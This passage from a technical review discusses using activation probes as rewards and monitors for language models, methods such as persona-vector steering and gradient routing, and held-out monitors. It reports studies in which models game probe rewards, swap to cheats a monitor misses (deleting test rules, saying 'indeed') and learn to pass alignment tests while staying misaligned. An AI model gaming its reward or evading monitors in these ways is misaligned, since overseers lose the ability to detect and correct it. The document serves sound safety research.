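The 35 points come from inserting corrections into the text. When the probes flag a claim, the policy writes its follow-up into the answer and continues from there, so later sentences don't build on the error. The policy may also become more careful after reading its own corrections. Much of this effect doesn't require training. In a summary for general readers, Prasad and colleagues say that untrained Gemma achieved a 24.9% reduction this way, although most of its follow-ups were poor. When resolved claims are also counted, the untrained system's reduction was about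 31%, so training and best-of-32 selection account for less than half of the headline figure.

Inserted follow-ups also reduced the number of claims per answer, from about 64 to 59. The share of claims that were false fell from 28% to 16%, so making fewer claims does not fully explain the drop in false ones.

The last 13 points are a net figure. The follow-ups resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but they also retracted or "corrected" about 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though it stays in the answer, followed by the retraction. That is reasonable for someone who reads the whole answer, but less so for someone who copies out one sentence and could miss the retraction.

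Gemini produced the labels for the probes and also graded these results. If it systematically mislabels some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake, training will reward the policy for it, and the evaluation won't detect it. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which helps, but an evaluation with a different grader would be better evidence.

### Costs and alternatives

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Their estimate works out to 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million follow-ups.

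The comparison leaves out the cost of training the reward probes, for which Gemini graded about 660,000 follow-ups. At 3.5 cents each, this would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a first run from 90-fold to about 13-fold. Later runs could reuse the probes. Other tasks may need far fewer labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes to estimate the probability that an answer meets each criterion on a list, and rewards the policy with these probabilities. The labels for its reward probe cost about $2.43.

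A simpler option would be to ask Gemma to rate its own follow-ups. Prasad and colleagues tested this without training by drawing 256 follow-ups per claim from the original model. They used a majority vote to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, then picked the best follow-up of that type using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. A single follow-up resolved 17% of the correctly flagged claims. Selecting from 256 raised this to 34% with the probes but only 22% with Gemma's ratings. (The gap is nearly 15 points in the paper's text but about 13 in its results table.) Gemma's activations evidently contain more information about which follow-ups are good than its written ratings do. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on those ratings hallucinated more than before.

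Another alternative is supervised fine-tuning on the graded follow-ups. With follow-ups inserted, it achieved a 39% reduction, compared with 58% for the full system, and it did not make the model's own answers more accurate. This comparison used only one training run, but it suggests that the gains don't come merely from training Gemma on more of Gemini's labels.

### What else changed

On ten standard benchmarks, the policy's scores stayed within one point of the original model's, except on the general knowledge test MMLU, where they fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these results are not very informative. The original model scored only 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark for which Google reports 83.8%, so the test set-up apparently missed most of its ability. Without inserted follow-ups, Gemini preferred the policy's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time.

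The reward also had a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. The original Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. The trained policy kept almost none, presumably because keeping a claim was never rewarded. It therefore depends entirely on the monitor being right. This is tolerable with about one false alarm per answer, but a less accurate monitor would make the same policy retract true statements often.

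In about 3% of answers, an inserted retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail about the case, then wrote that it had never heard of it, and then kept retracting whatever it said about the case.

### Did the probes survive?

Prasad and colleagues used the frozen copy to compute the rewards, but they also want to run the probes on the policy's own activations. A service would then need to host only one model, and the probes could still work as monitors. They write in their summary that the probes survived because "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support that comparison, because with a frozen copy computing the rewards, the policy would have earned nothing by changing its own representations.

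Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by drawing 32 follow-ups per claim from the trained policy and using the probes to choose among them. They ran the probes on either the policy's activations or the original Gemma's, and in both cases the chosen follow-ups resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged claims. They describe this as a test on a single seed (one training run), but their results table lists three seeds, whose results agree.

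Because the follow-ups were the same in both cases, only the activations could have changed the result. However, the test would probably have missed considerable damage to the probe, since even a badly damaged one might have lowered the result by just a few points. A single follow-up from the trained policy already succeeds 52% of the time, so choosing among 32 adds only about 3 points, compared with 14 before training.

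A less reassuring explanation for the small gain is that most of the policy's follow-ups may now score well, including those that fail. Comparing the probes' average estimate with Gemini's verdicts throughout training could test this. If the probes' estimates averaged 80% but Gemini rated 52% of follow-ups successful, the policy would have learned to write follow-ups that the probes overrate.

The monitoring probes are a separate case because their scores were never part of the reward. The table is calculated from the same results. Its last column is approximate because a flagged passage doesn't always match a single claim.

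| Model and setting | False claims caught | Other claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, plain answers | 62% | 2.6% |
| Original, follow-ups inserted | 62% | 2.5% |
| Trained, plain answers | 61% | 2.6% |
| Trained, follow-ups inserted | 56% | 1.8% |

Training made almost no difference on plain answers. The share of errors caught fell only when the trained policy inserted its follow-ups, which is how the full system runs. The policy's better corrections may have prevented the obvious errors and left the harder ones. False alarms fell as well, so all the scores may also have dropped while the threshold stayed at 0.7. In that case, lowering the threshold would restore much of the lost detection.

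### Isolating damage to a probe

These figures can't settle the matter because both the text and the activations changed between the rows. Separating the two effects takes four measurements with the same probe:

| | Original model's activations | Trained policy's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the original model | Starting accuracy | Effect of changed activations alone |
| Text by the trained policy | Effect of changed text alone | Both effects |

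The top right cell isolates damage to the probe. Filling it in requires running a fixed set of labelled texts through both models and comparing the probe's AUC and its true and false positive rates at the old threshold. The figures above for the monitoring probes compare only the top left and bottom right cells. The test of the reward probes also held the text fixed, by comparing the two bottom cells, but measured the result only through selection.

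Even damage in the top right cell may not come from using the probe as a reward, since Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often degrades probes. Training a second policy for equally long on a reward from another source would show how much damage to expect anyway. It also helps to test the trained policy with a probe that played no part in training and with one refitted to the new activations. The refitted probe shows whether those activations still contain the information.

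### Toxicity: old, held-out and refitted probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) made most of these comparisons on a small scale. They trained a version of Gemma-3-1B that had no safety training to respond to toxic online comments. They used labels from a separate text classifier to train linear probes that predict whether a response is toxic.

They used the probes in two ways. One was preference training, where the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and the response with the lowest probe score was labeled preferred and the one with the highest rejected. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. As before, the probe scores came from the frozen original model, so the policy's own activations never affected the labels.

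For supervised training, the model learned to predict toxic comments while a penalty lowered the probe's score. The loss was

L = L_text + λ p(h)

where L_text is the usual prediction loss, p(h) the probe's toxicity estimate and λ the strength of the penalty. Gradients flowed through the probe into the model's activations. Since the training text was fixed, the penalty could only lower the score by changing the activations, which makes this a much more direct threat to the probe.

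The toxicity rates below are for 100 test comments. The untrained model's rate was 22 to 23%.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preference, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preference, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
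| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

After preference training, both old and refitted probes still detected toxicity. After supervised training with a penalty, the old probes did slightly worse, and the refitted ones did about as well as without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order, so a lower threshold would recover much of the accuracy. The penalty also had little effect, since the difference between 38% and 35% is only three responses and could easily be chance. The probes might stop working under a penalty strong enough to change the model's behaviour.

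Surprisingly, the probes did worst when a text classifier chose the pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences derived from a probe rewards preserving the features that the probe uses. But the result comes from a single training run, and there are simpler explanations. The classifier that chose the pairs also determined which responses counted as toxic, so the toxic responses that remained after training were probably borderline cases. The refitted probes also scored lower than the old held-out ones (0.77 against 0.87). Refitting should normally help, so too few toxic responses may have remained to fit a new probe properly.

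Toxicity is also an easy test case because it is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether preference training removed the toxic processing inside the model or only the toxic output.

### Newer tests of survival

Fel and colleagues studied the question on larger models and several kinds of training. They also work at Goodfire, and their paper shares several authors with the hallucination study, so it is not an independent replication. They distinguish three things that can happen to a concept when training penalises a probe's score for it: it can move to a new direction, where a refitted linear probe finds it; it can disappear from the layer; or it can persist in a form that only a non-linear probe can read. The old probe may fail in all three cases, so its failure alone doesn't show which one occurred.

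In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, a probe-based penalty suppressed cheating while the policy kept solving tasks honestly. When gradients flowed through the probe's score, the original probe became much less accurate even though the cheating had stopped, but a refitted linear probe worked. When no gradient flowed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

In a second experiment, on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared a frozen reader, which used the difference between average activations as its direction, with probes that they continually updated during training. At the same level of usefulness, the policy trained with the frozen reader was less harmful, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in its activations. This supports Goodfire's original choice of a frozen reader, at least over the updated probes tested in this experiment.

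Blocking the gradient may not be enough if the probe reads the policy's current activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a penalty in the reward alone could shift those activations and lower the probe's scores. Leaving flagged answers out of training did not have this effect.

### A correctness probe that failed

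*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), an unreviewed student report from a Stanford course, describes a probe that was excellent at selecting answers but harmful as a reward. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to combine three or four given numbers into an equation with a specified result. A program can check such answers exactly.

Yeung and Ramaswamy used a linear probe that predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether a model's answer would be right. Choosing among 16 answers with the probe raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. They then made the probe's estimate the entire reward. Over 100 training steps, the average estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy held steady for about the first 20 steps, so a short trial would have looked harmless. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, also ended with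 an estimate of 0.99 and much lower accuracy.

The policy had learned to write in a structured, step-by-step style, which often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. By the end of the second run, every response used this style, so it no longer indicated whether an answer was correct.

The students reloaded the reader from the latest version of the policy in each round, so its activations could change during training, although the report calls it frozen. Keeping the reader fixed would probably not have prevented the failure, since a change in writing style can raise the score on its own. The probe's position made the failure worse. It read the activations at the end of the reasoning, before the model wrote its final answer, so nothing in that answer could affect the reward.

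Goodfire, by contrast, applied its probes to the whole follow-up and had a separate judge check the text. It also used a larger model and far more labels, and it kept the reader fixed. Because the two setups differ in so many ways, their results don't show which precaution mattered most.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training gave the probe's direction a causal role. Before training, steering along that direction affected accuracy no more than steering in a random direction. After training, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than steering in a random direction, but only at one of three steering strengths. With about 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

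They had more success when they kept the exact checker in the reward. In one version, they multiplied the checker's score by the probe's estimate. Since the checker gives wrong answers at most 0.1, a high probe score could no longer give them a high reward. Accuracy on held-out problems was 61%, compared with 58% for training on the checker alone, but the difference was not significant when they counted one answer per problem.

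Their safest proposal uses the probe only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make training less noisy. For answer i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ

where rᵢ is the checker's score and bᵢ the average probe estimate for the other answers to the same prompt. Because bᵢ does not depend on answer i, its average effect on the update is

E[bᵢ ∇log π(y)] = bᵢ Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = bᵢ ∇Σ π(y) = 0

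since the probabilities always sum to 1. Raising the probe's score therefore gains the policy nothing on average. A bad probe can still make training noisier. If half the answers are right but the probe gives all of them 0.99, the right ones get an advantage of 0.01 and the wrong ones about −0.99, so almost every sampled answer is pushed down and the policy learns from small differences between large corrections.

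This argument is theoretical. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for the baseline but never ran the experiment. The method also needs a checker to supply rᵢ, so it can't replace the checker on tasks such as long factual answers, where checking takes too many resources.

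## Changing activations, gradients or data during training

A reward makes whole answers more or less likely, but it doesn't specify which of the model's representations change. Developers can influence those changes more directly during training by adding a vector to the model's activations, removing or penalising one, or blocking part of an update. Some of these methods don't score answers at all and need only a direction that represents the unwanted concept.

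Most of the experiments try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model that learned to write insecure code also began to advocate harm to humans. A useful method must prevent the unwanted behavior while still letting the model learn what the developer wants from the data.

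### Four operations

Let h be an activation and v a vector of length 1 that stands for the concept. Steering adds a multiple of v:

h' = h + a·v

Ablation removes whatever h contains along v. It is the same erasure that tests whether a model uses a probe's direction, with a simpler formula because v has length 1:

h' = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Ablation also removes the component along v from the gradient that flows back to earlier layers. A gradient of (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2), so the earlier layers get no signal to change the first number of h.

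Another operation adds a penalty such as λ(h·v)² to the training loss and backpropagates it through the activations, much as Wehner and Fritz did with their toxicity probe. If v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the penalty's gradient is (6λ, 0), so minimizing the penalty pushes the first number in h towards zero and has no effect on the second.

Finally, a developer can edit the gradients instead of the activations, either by masking them for certain weights and training examples or by removing some of their components. Filtering an example out of the training data is the extreme case, because it sets that example's whole gradient to zero.

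These operations differ in how they affect what the model learns from the training text. If the text is full of flattery, the model can lower its loss only by predicting flattering words. A steering vector can make those words more likely without changing the weights, so less weight change is needed to lower the loss. Ablation and penalties block one way of producing flattery, but any other way still lowers the loss.

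### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, rebuilt the automated procedure for finding one:

1. A language model writes 50 questions and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite.
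2. The model that the developer wants to train answers every question ten times under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answers. A pair of answers stays in only if the first shows the trait, the second doesn't, and both are coherent.
4. The average activation over the second group of answers, subtracted from the average over the first, gives a vector for each pair of prompts. The persona vector is the mean of the five.

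This takes up to 5,000 answers per trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the developer then chooses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. The directions seem to last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the model after all its later training, even though some of it, mainly the DPO stage, suppressed the traits.

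Preventative steering adds a times the persona vector v to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the model starts with a value of 1 along v, and fitting the training answers requires a value of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the value by 2, and the model keeps the trait. If a = 2, the added vector supplies the whole difference, so the weights need not change, and the value returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If a = 1, the weights supply the remaining 1, and the value ends at 2. If a = 5, the weights have to lower the value by 3, so it ends at −2, and the model has less of the trait than it had at the start.

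In this simplified picture, making v uninformative doesn't improve the model's fit to the data as long as the vector is helping. If too much of the vector is added, making v uninformative could improve the fit, because the model would do better if its later layers ignored v.

### Effects and costs of preventative steering

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, recommended the method because it preserves a model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the trained trait scored 89% to 100%. The last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

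| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

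Steering against hallucination barely reduced hallucination in Llama but cut its compliance with harmful requests by almost two thirds. Much of that drop may come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucinated answers had apparently weakened. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only MMLU would not have noticed these effects.

More refusals of harmful requests are welcome, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless ones, which may have risen too. The side effects also depend on the test. When the larger Qwen model was steered against sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on a second benchmark, but its HarmBench result didn't change. Each figure comes from a single run.

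Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with other methods in nine set-ups where the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. Of the four existing methods, steering and inoculation prompting struck the best balance between teaching the wanted trait and preventing the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterwards. Their own method, which replaces the steering vector with a small set of frozen extra weights trained to show the unwanted trait, did better on average, but the error bars are too wide to say by how much.

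Three of the nine set-ups involved traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, such as hate speech in a safety-trained model. Steering worked in two of the three, while inoculation prompting had almost no success. No pair passed the original filter for selecting answers, so the researchers had to loosen it to get a vector.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defences, including steering with an "evil" persona vector. Mixing in ordinary training examples gave the best results overall, provided the examples were chosen by how much the likelihoods assigned to them by an aligned and a misaligned model differed, in either direction. The middling results for preventative steering warrant some caution, because most of the groups that have tested it, apart from Tang and colleagues, were promoting something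 else.

### Screening the training data

A developer can also use a persona vector to find suspect training examples before fine-tuning. The developer runs the model over each example, averages the activations over the answer's tokens, and takes the dot product with v. A high value alone can mislead, because a request to write a villain's speech raises it for any answer. The developer therefore has the model answer the same prompt before fine-tuning, and subtracts the value for that answer. If a training answer scores 2.4 and the model's own answer 0.6, the difference of 1.8 suggests that the example would push the model towards the trait. Training on a villain's speech that scores 2.2 would change little if the model's own version scores 2.0.

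The scores are fixed before training begins, so training can't reward the model for making v uninformative. But bad examples that the screen misses can still do harm. Suppose half of 1,000 examples are bad, and the screen removes 90% of those and nothing else. The remaining 550 examples include 50 bad ones, or 9%. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code still showed misalignment when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the training data.

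Even when the right examples are found, deleting them may not be the best response. *Correct, Don't Delete* describes earlier results with deletion as mixed. It compares deleting bad medical answers to replacing each one with a corrected answer to the same prompt. Unlike deletion, replacement still lets the model learn from the prompt.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer first fine-tunes the model, runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, and subtracts their activations. The main directions in these differences, or the matching features of a sparse autoencoder, are candidates for what the model has learned. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each candidate most and selects the candidates that represent an unwanted concept. The developer then returns to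 the original model and fine-tunes it while ablating the selected directions at several layers. The finished model runs without the ablation.

CAFT needs no labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, but it does need a complete training run that went wrong and someone to recognise the concept. It should work best when the model can fit the data well without the concept. If it can't, any other direction that can express the concept becomes useful for fitting the data, because the ablation removes anything expressed along v.

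Two independent tests found limited benefits. Riché and colleagues tested CAFT in nine set-ups, where it did worse on average than preventative steering. However, they had changed the method, so the result isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. They took the activation differences from extra weights that they had trained on the unwanted trait alone, and let a language model choose among the top five directions at each of three layers. They expected the change to make the directions cleaner.

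*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT to try to reduce the bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations towards the fine-tuning subject matter. The method subtracted a projection at the middle layer on every forward pass. The bias fell modestly, but a substantial part of it persisted in every model tested. Ablating only one layer left the rest of the network able to carry the same information.

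### A loss on activations

Chen and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the projection onto a trait's direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they reported that this failed because training pushed the model to represent the trait along other directions. The penalty directly favours making the chosen direction uninformative, since the loss falls whenever the trait moves to other directions.

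Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had much more success with a more selective penalty. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had become broadly misaligned after learning to give bad financial advice. From a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features at layer 20, they took the features whose average activation differed most between the two models. They then used steering to select the features that made the original model misbehave when pushed in the direction of the change and made the misaligned copy behave better when pushed back. This left twenty features.

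During a fresh fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model under training and z₀ its activation in the frozen copy. If z₀ is 0.5 and z is 0.8, the penalty is 0.09λ. If z is 0.3, there is none, so the model remains free to use the feature less. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

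Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with a penalty strength of λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing every layer after the twentieth worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. The same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained on bad advice or faulty code in other fields. Across six fields, a penalty of intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task of giving bad advice fell by about 4%. Preventative steering had a worse trade-off throughout the comparison.

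Those results came after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations and tested each:

- The 20 features might have changed their meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which counts against this, but only weakly, because good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still means the same thing.
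- The layers after the twentieth might have learned to produce the behaviour themselves. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
- Layer 20 might carry the misalignment in other features. When the researchers replaced its activations with the original model's as each new token appeared, the misalignment disappeared. A new search at layer 20 then found further features that could steer the behaviour, and penalising old and new ones together kept misalignment lower.

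The evidence favours the last explanation. The penalty kept working as designed, but the behaviour moved to features outside the 20 it penalised. A developer would have to decide when to stop training without any warning from those 20 features.

### Splitting a gradient into parts

Goodfire proposes to intervene one step earlier, in what each example teaches. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that solves a maths problem in pirate-speak. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths and also makes it talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can show both effects before the weights change. For each feature, Goodfire computes

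average over tokens of z (d·g)

where z is the feature's activation, d its direction and g the gradient of the loss at that token's activation. Features with large values are those that the example would affect most, and their labels might read "arithmetic" or "pirate speech". A developer could then apply the part of the update that concerns arithmetic and drop the rest. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually make this choice for every example.

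Simply deleting the pirate component doesn't work, as the essay says. Suppose an update would move the activations by (2, 3, 0.5), where the components are pirate speech, arithmetic and an unlabelled direction that also makes pirate words slightly more likely. Deleting the first component leaves (0, 3, 0.5). After four such steps, the activations have moved by 2 along the unlabelled direction, as far as one ordinary update would have moved them along the pirate direction. In ordinary training, the push along the unlabelled direction would fade once the model had learned to predict pirate words. With the pirate component deleted, the model still predicts those words poorly, so the push continues.

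Goodfire's maxim warns against fighting backpropagation in this way. The company says it can modify the flow of gradients in ways that training has not got around in its experiments so far. The essay doesn't disclose the algorithm, so outsiders can't judge how it avoids the problem.

Critics object that the selection would be safe only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every component. Otherwise, they argue, the training pressure would shift to the parts developers don't understand. Goodfire replies that useful control doesn't require complete understanding, because broad traits such as caution or verbosity are fairly easy to detect and shape. It adds that people have wrongly ruled out such methods before testing them. The reply is reasonable for verbosity, where a leftover trace does little harm, but weaker for deception, because any deception that remains is the main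 concern and Goodfire acknowledges that current tools miss much of the structure in a model's representations.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related method that finds the unwanted direction from the weight update, without labels, and edits the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. The model can therefore still use what it has already learned about the concept during training, which CAFT would prevent. But if the data keep rewarding the unwanted association, the model can still learn it another way after a single direction is removed, as in the pirate example.

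### Routing gradients to weights that will be removed

Another way to avoid working against backpropagation is to let the model learn the bad behaviour in weights that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, mask the gradients so that chosen examples update only chosen weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to remove a model's knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data.

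*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. The method adds two small sets of weights to every layer, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flags an answer, the kept weights are not updated and the update to the discarded weights is doubled. Unflagged answers update both sets. The monitors in these experiments are simple rules applied to the text, but a probe could flag answers instead.

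One of their toy tasks shows how this differs from a penalty. The model answers simple questions and gets an extra 0.1 reward for using words such as "actually" or "indeed", which stand in for cheating. The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". The table uses a penalty of 0.5.

| Answer | Flagged | Reward with a penalty | Reward with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
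| "A banana is actually yellow." | Yes | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The penalty makes "indeed" the best answer, and the models in the experiment learned to say it consistently. With routing, both cheats earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by fooling the monitor.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model returns a program and its own copy of the test, and it can cheat by replacing the test, deleting a rule from it or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only replaced tests. A reward penalty eliminated that form of cheating, but the model then deleted a rule in about 26% of its answers. Preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. With routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers removed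 the weights meant to be discarded. On a version of the puzzle with no opportunity to cheat, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

Undetected cheats do update the kept weights, and Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why those weights don't learn them. First, a model that already earns full reward from a detected cheat has little to gain from discovering another. Second, if the discarded weights have already made cheating likely, an undetected cheat is less surprising and produces a smaller update. Third, the discarded weights may absorb most of the remaining update. The arithmetic results fit the first reason, since undetected cheats hardly ever appeared there. But the first reason can't explain the supervised experiment below, where the model doesn't generate its own training data. The evidence for the other two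 is thin.

In that experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, about half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheats. They then asked the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and one trained with the same extra weights but no routing cheated on about 80%. Without a request to cheat, models trained with most of the methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, and the differences between methods were unclear. The researchers did one training run per method.

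Routing has drawbacks. If the policy cheats in every answer, it produces no honest ones to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the discarded weights. Ward and colleagues guard against this by training the kept weights alone on separate tasks that don't allow the same cheats. Without this extra training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy tasks, though not in the arithmetic experiment. The researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would need routing.

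### Testing the trained model

Standard test questions can miss problems that remain after any of these methods. Dubiński and colleagues found that several popular remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on harmless data, removed it on the usual test questions but not on prompts that resembled the bad training data. Tests should therefore include such prompts and, as with reward probes, a comparison model trained on the same data without the intervention.

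| Method | Does the model gain by making the direction uninformative? | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Not while the vector helps it fit the data; possibly if the dose is too large | Add the vector again and check that the trait still rises; without it, test refusals of harmful and harmless requests |
| Screening data | No, since the scores are final before training | Train one copy on the removed examples and one on random examples, and compare the trait |
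| Concept ablation | No, but it can gain by expressing the concept along another direction | With the ablation off, repeat the search for directions and test the behaviour |
| Loss on activations | Yes, if the data reward the concept | Train for longer, refit the detector, and replace activations with the original model's to locate the behaviour |
| Deleting gradient components | It gains by using a component that the developer didn't delete | Search the new activations for the concept with a tool that didn't choose the components |
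| Gradient routing | No, since the reward ignores the flag | Remove the discarded weights and test for misbehaviour that the monitor can't recognise |

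## Keeping some monitors out of training

A developer who has used one detector in training needs another to judge the result. This second detector is called a held-out monitor, and its scores are kept out of training. A developer who finds a problem with it may discard the model, revise it or repair its training tasks. Some of these responses leave the monitor much less useful for the next test than others.

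### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In 2025, Matt MacDermott gave an example of a test that is useful for rejecting models but nearly useless for training them (summarised in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*). A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers want, but nine in ten of these ideas produce a misaligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

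If the developer tries 100 ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps trying new ideas until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so a small change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. If training makes that change, every model passes and the chance of an aligned one stays near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about what gradient descent would do. Training against a test that is harder to circumvent could give a better result.

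Discarding models is expensive because only 18 of the 100 pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass about 8.1 of the 9 remaining aligned models and 0.9 of the 9 remaining misaligned ones. This would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, but it would also raise the average number of runs to about 11. If the second test made the same errors as the first, it would pass the same 18 models and the chance would stay at 50%. Real tests fall between these two cases. If the second test caught only half of the misaligned models that the first one missed, the chance would be 64%.

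The share of ideas that work matters just as much. If it were only one in 100, a model that passed the first test would have an 8% chance of being aligned.

### Revising instead of starting again

MacDermott's calculation treats training runs as independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds for the next attempt. But a developer's ideas usually all come from the same people, data and theories. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%, but someone who knew only about the pass would put it at 50%.

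Developers may also revise a failed model instead of discarding it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

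MacDermott's numbers can show how well such revisions have to work. Of the 100 models, 82 fail the test, of which 81 are misaligned and 1 is aligned. Suppose the developer revises each one until it passes. Some revisions make a misaligned model aligned, and the others only teach it to pass.

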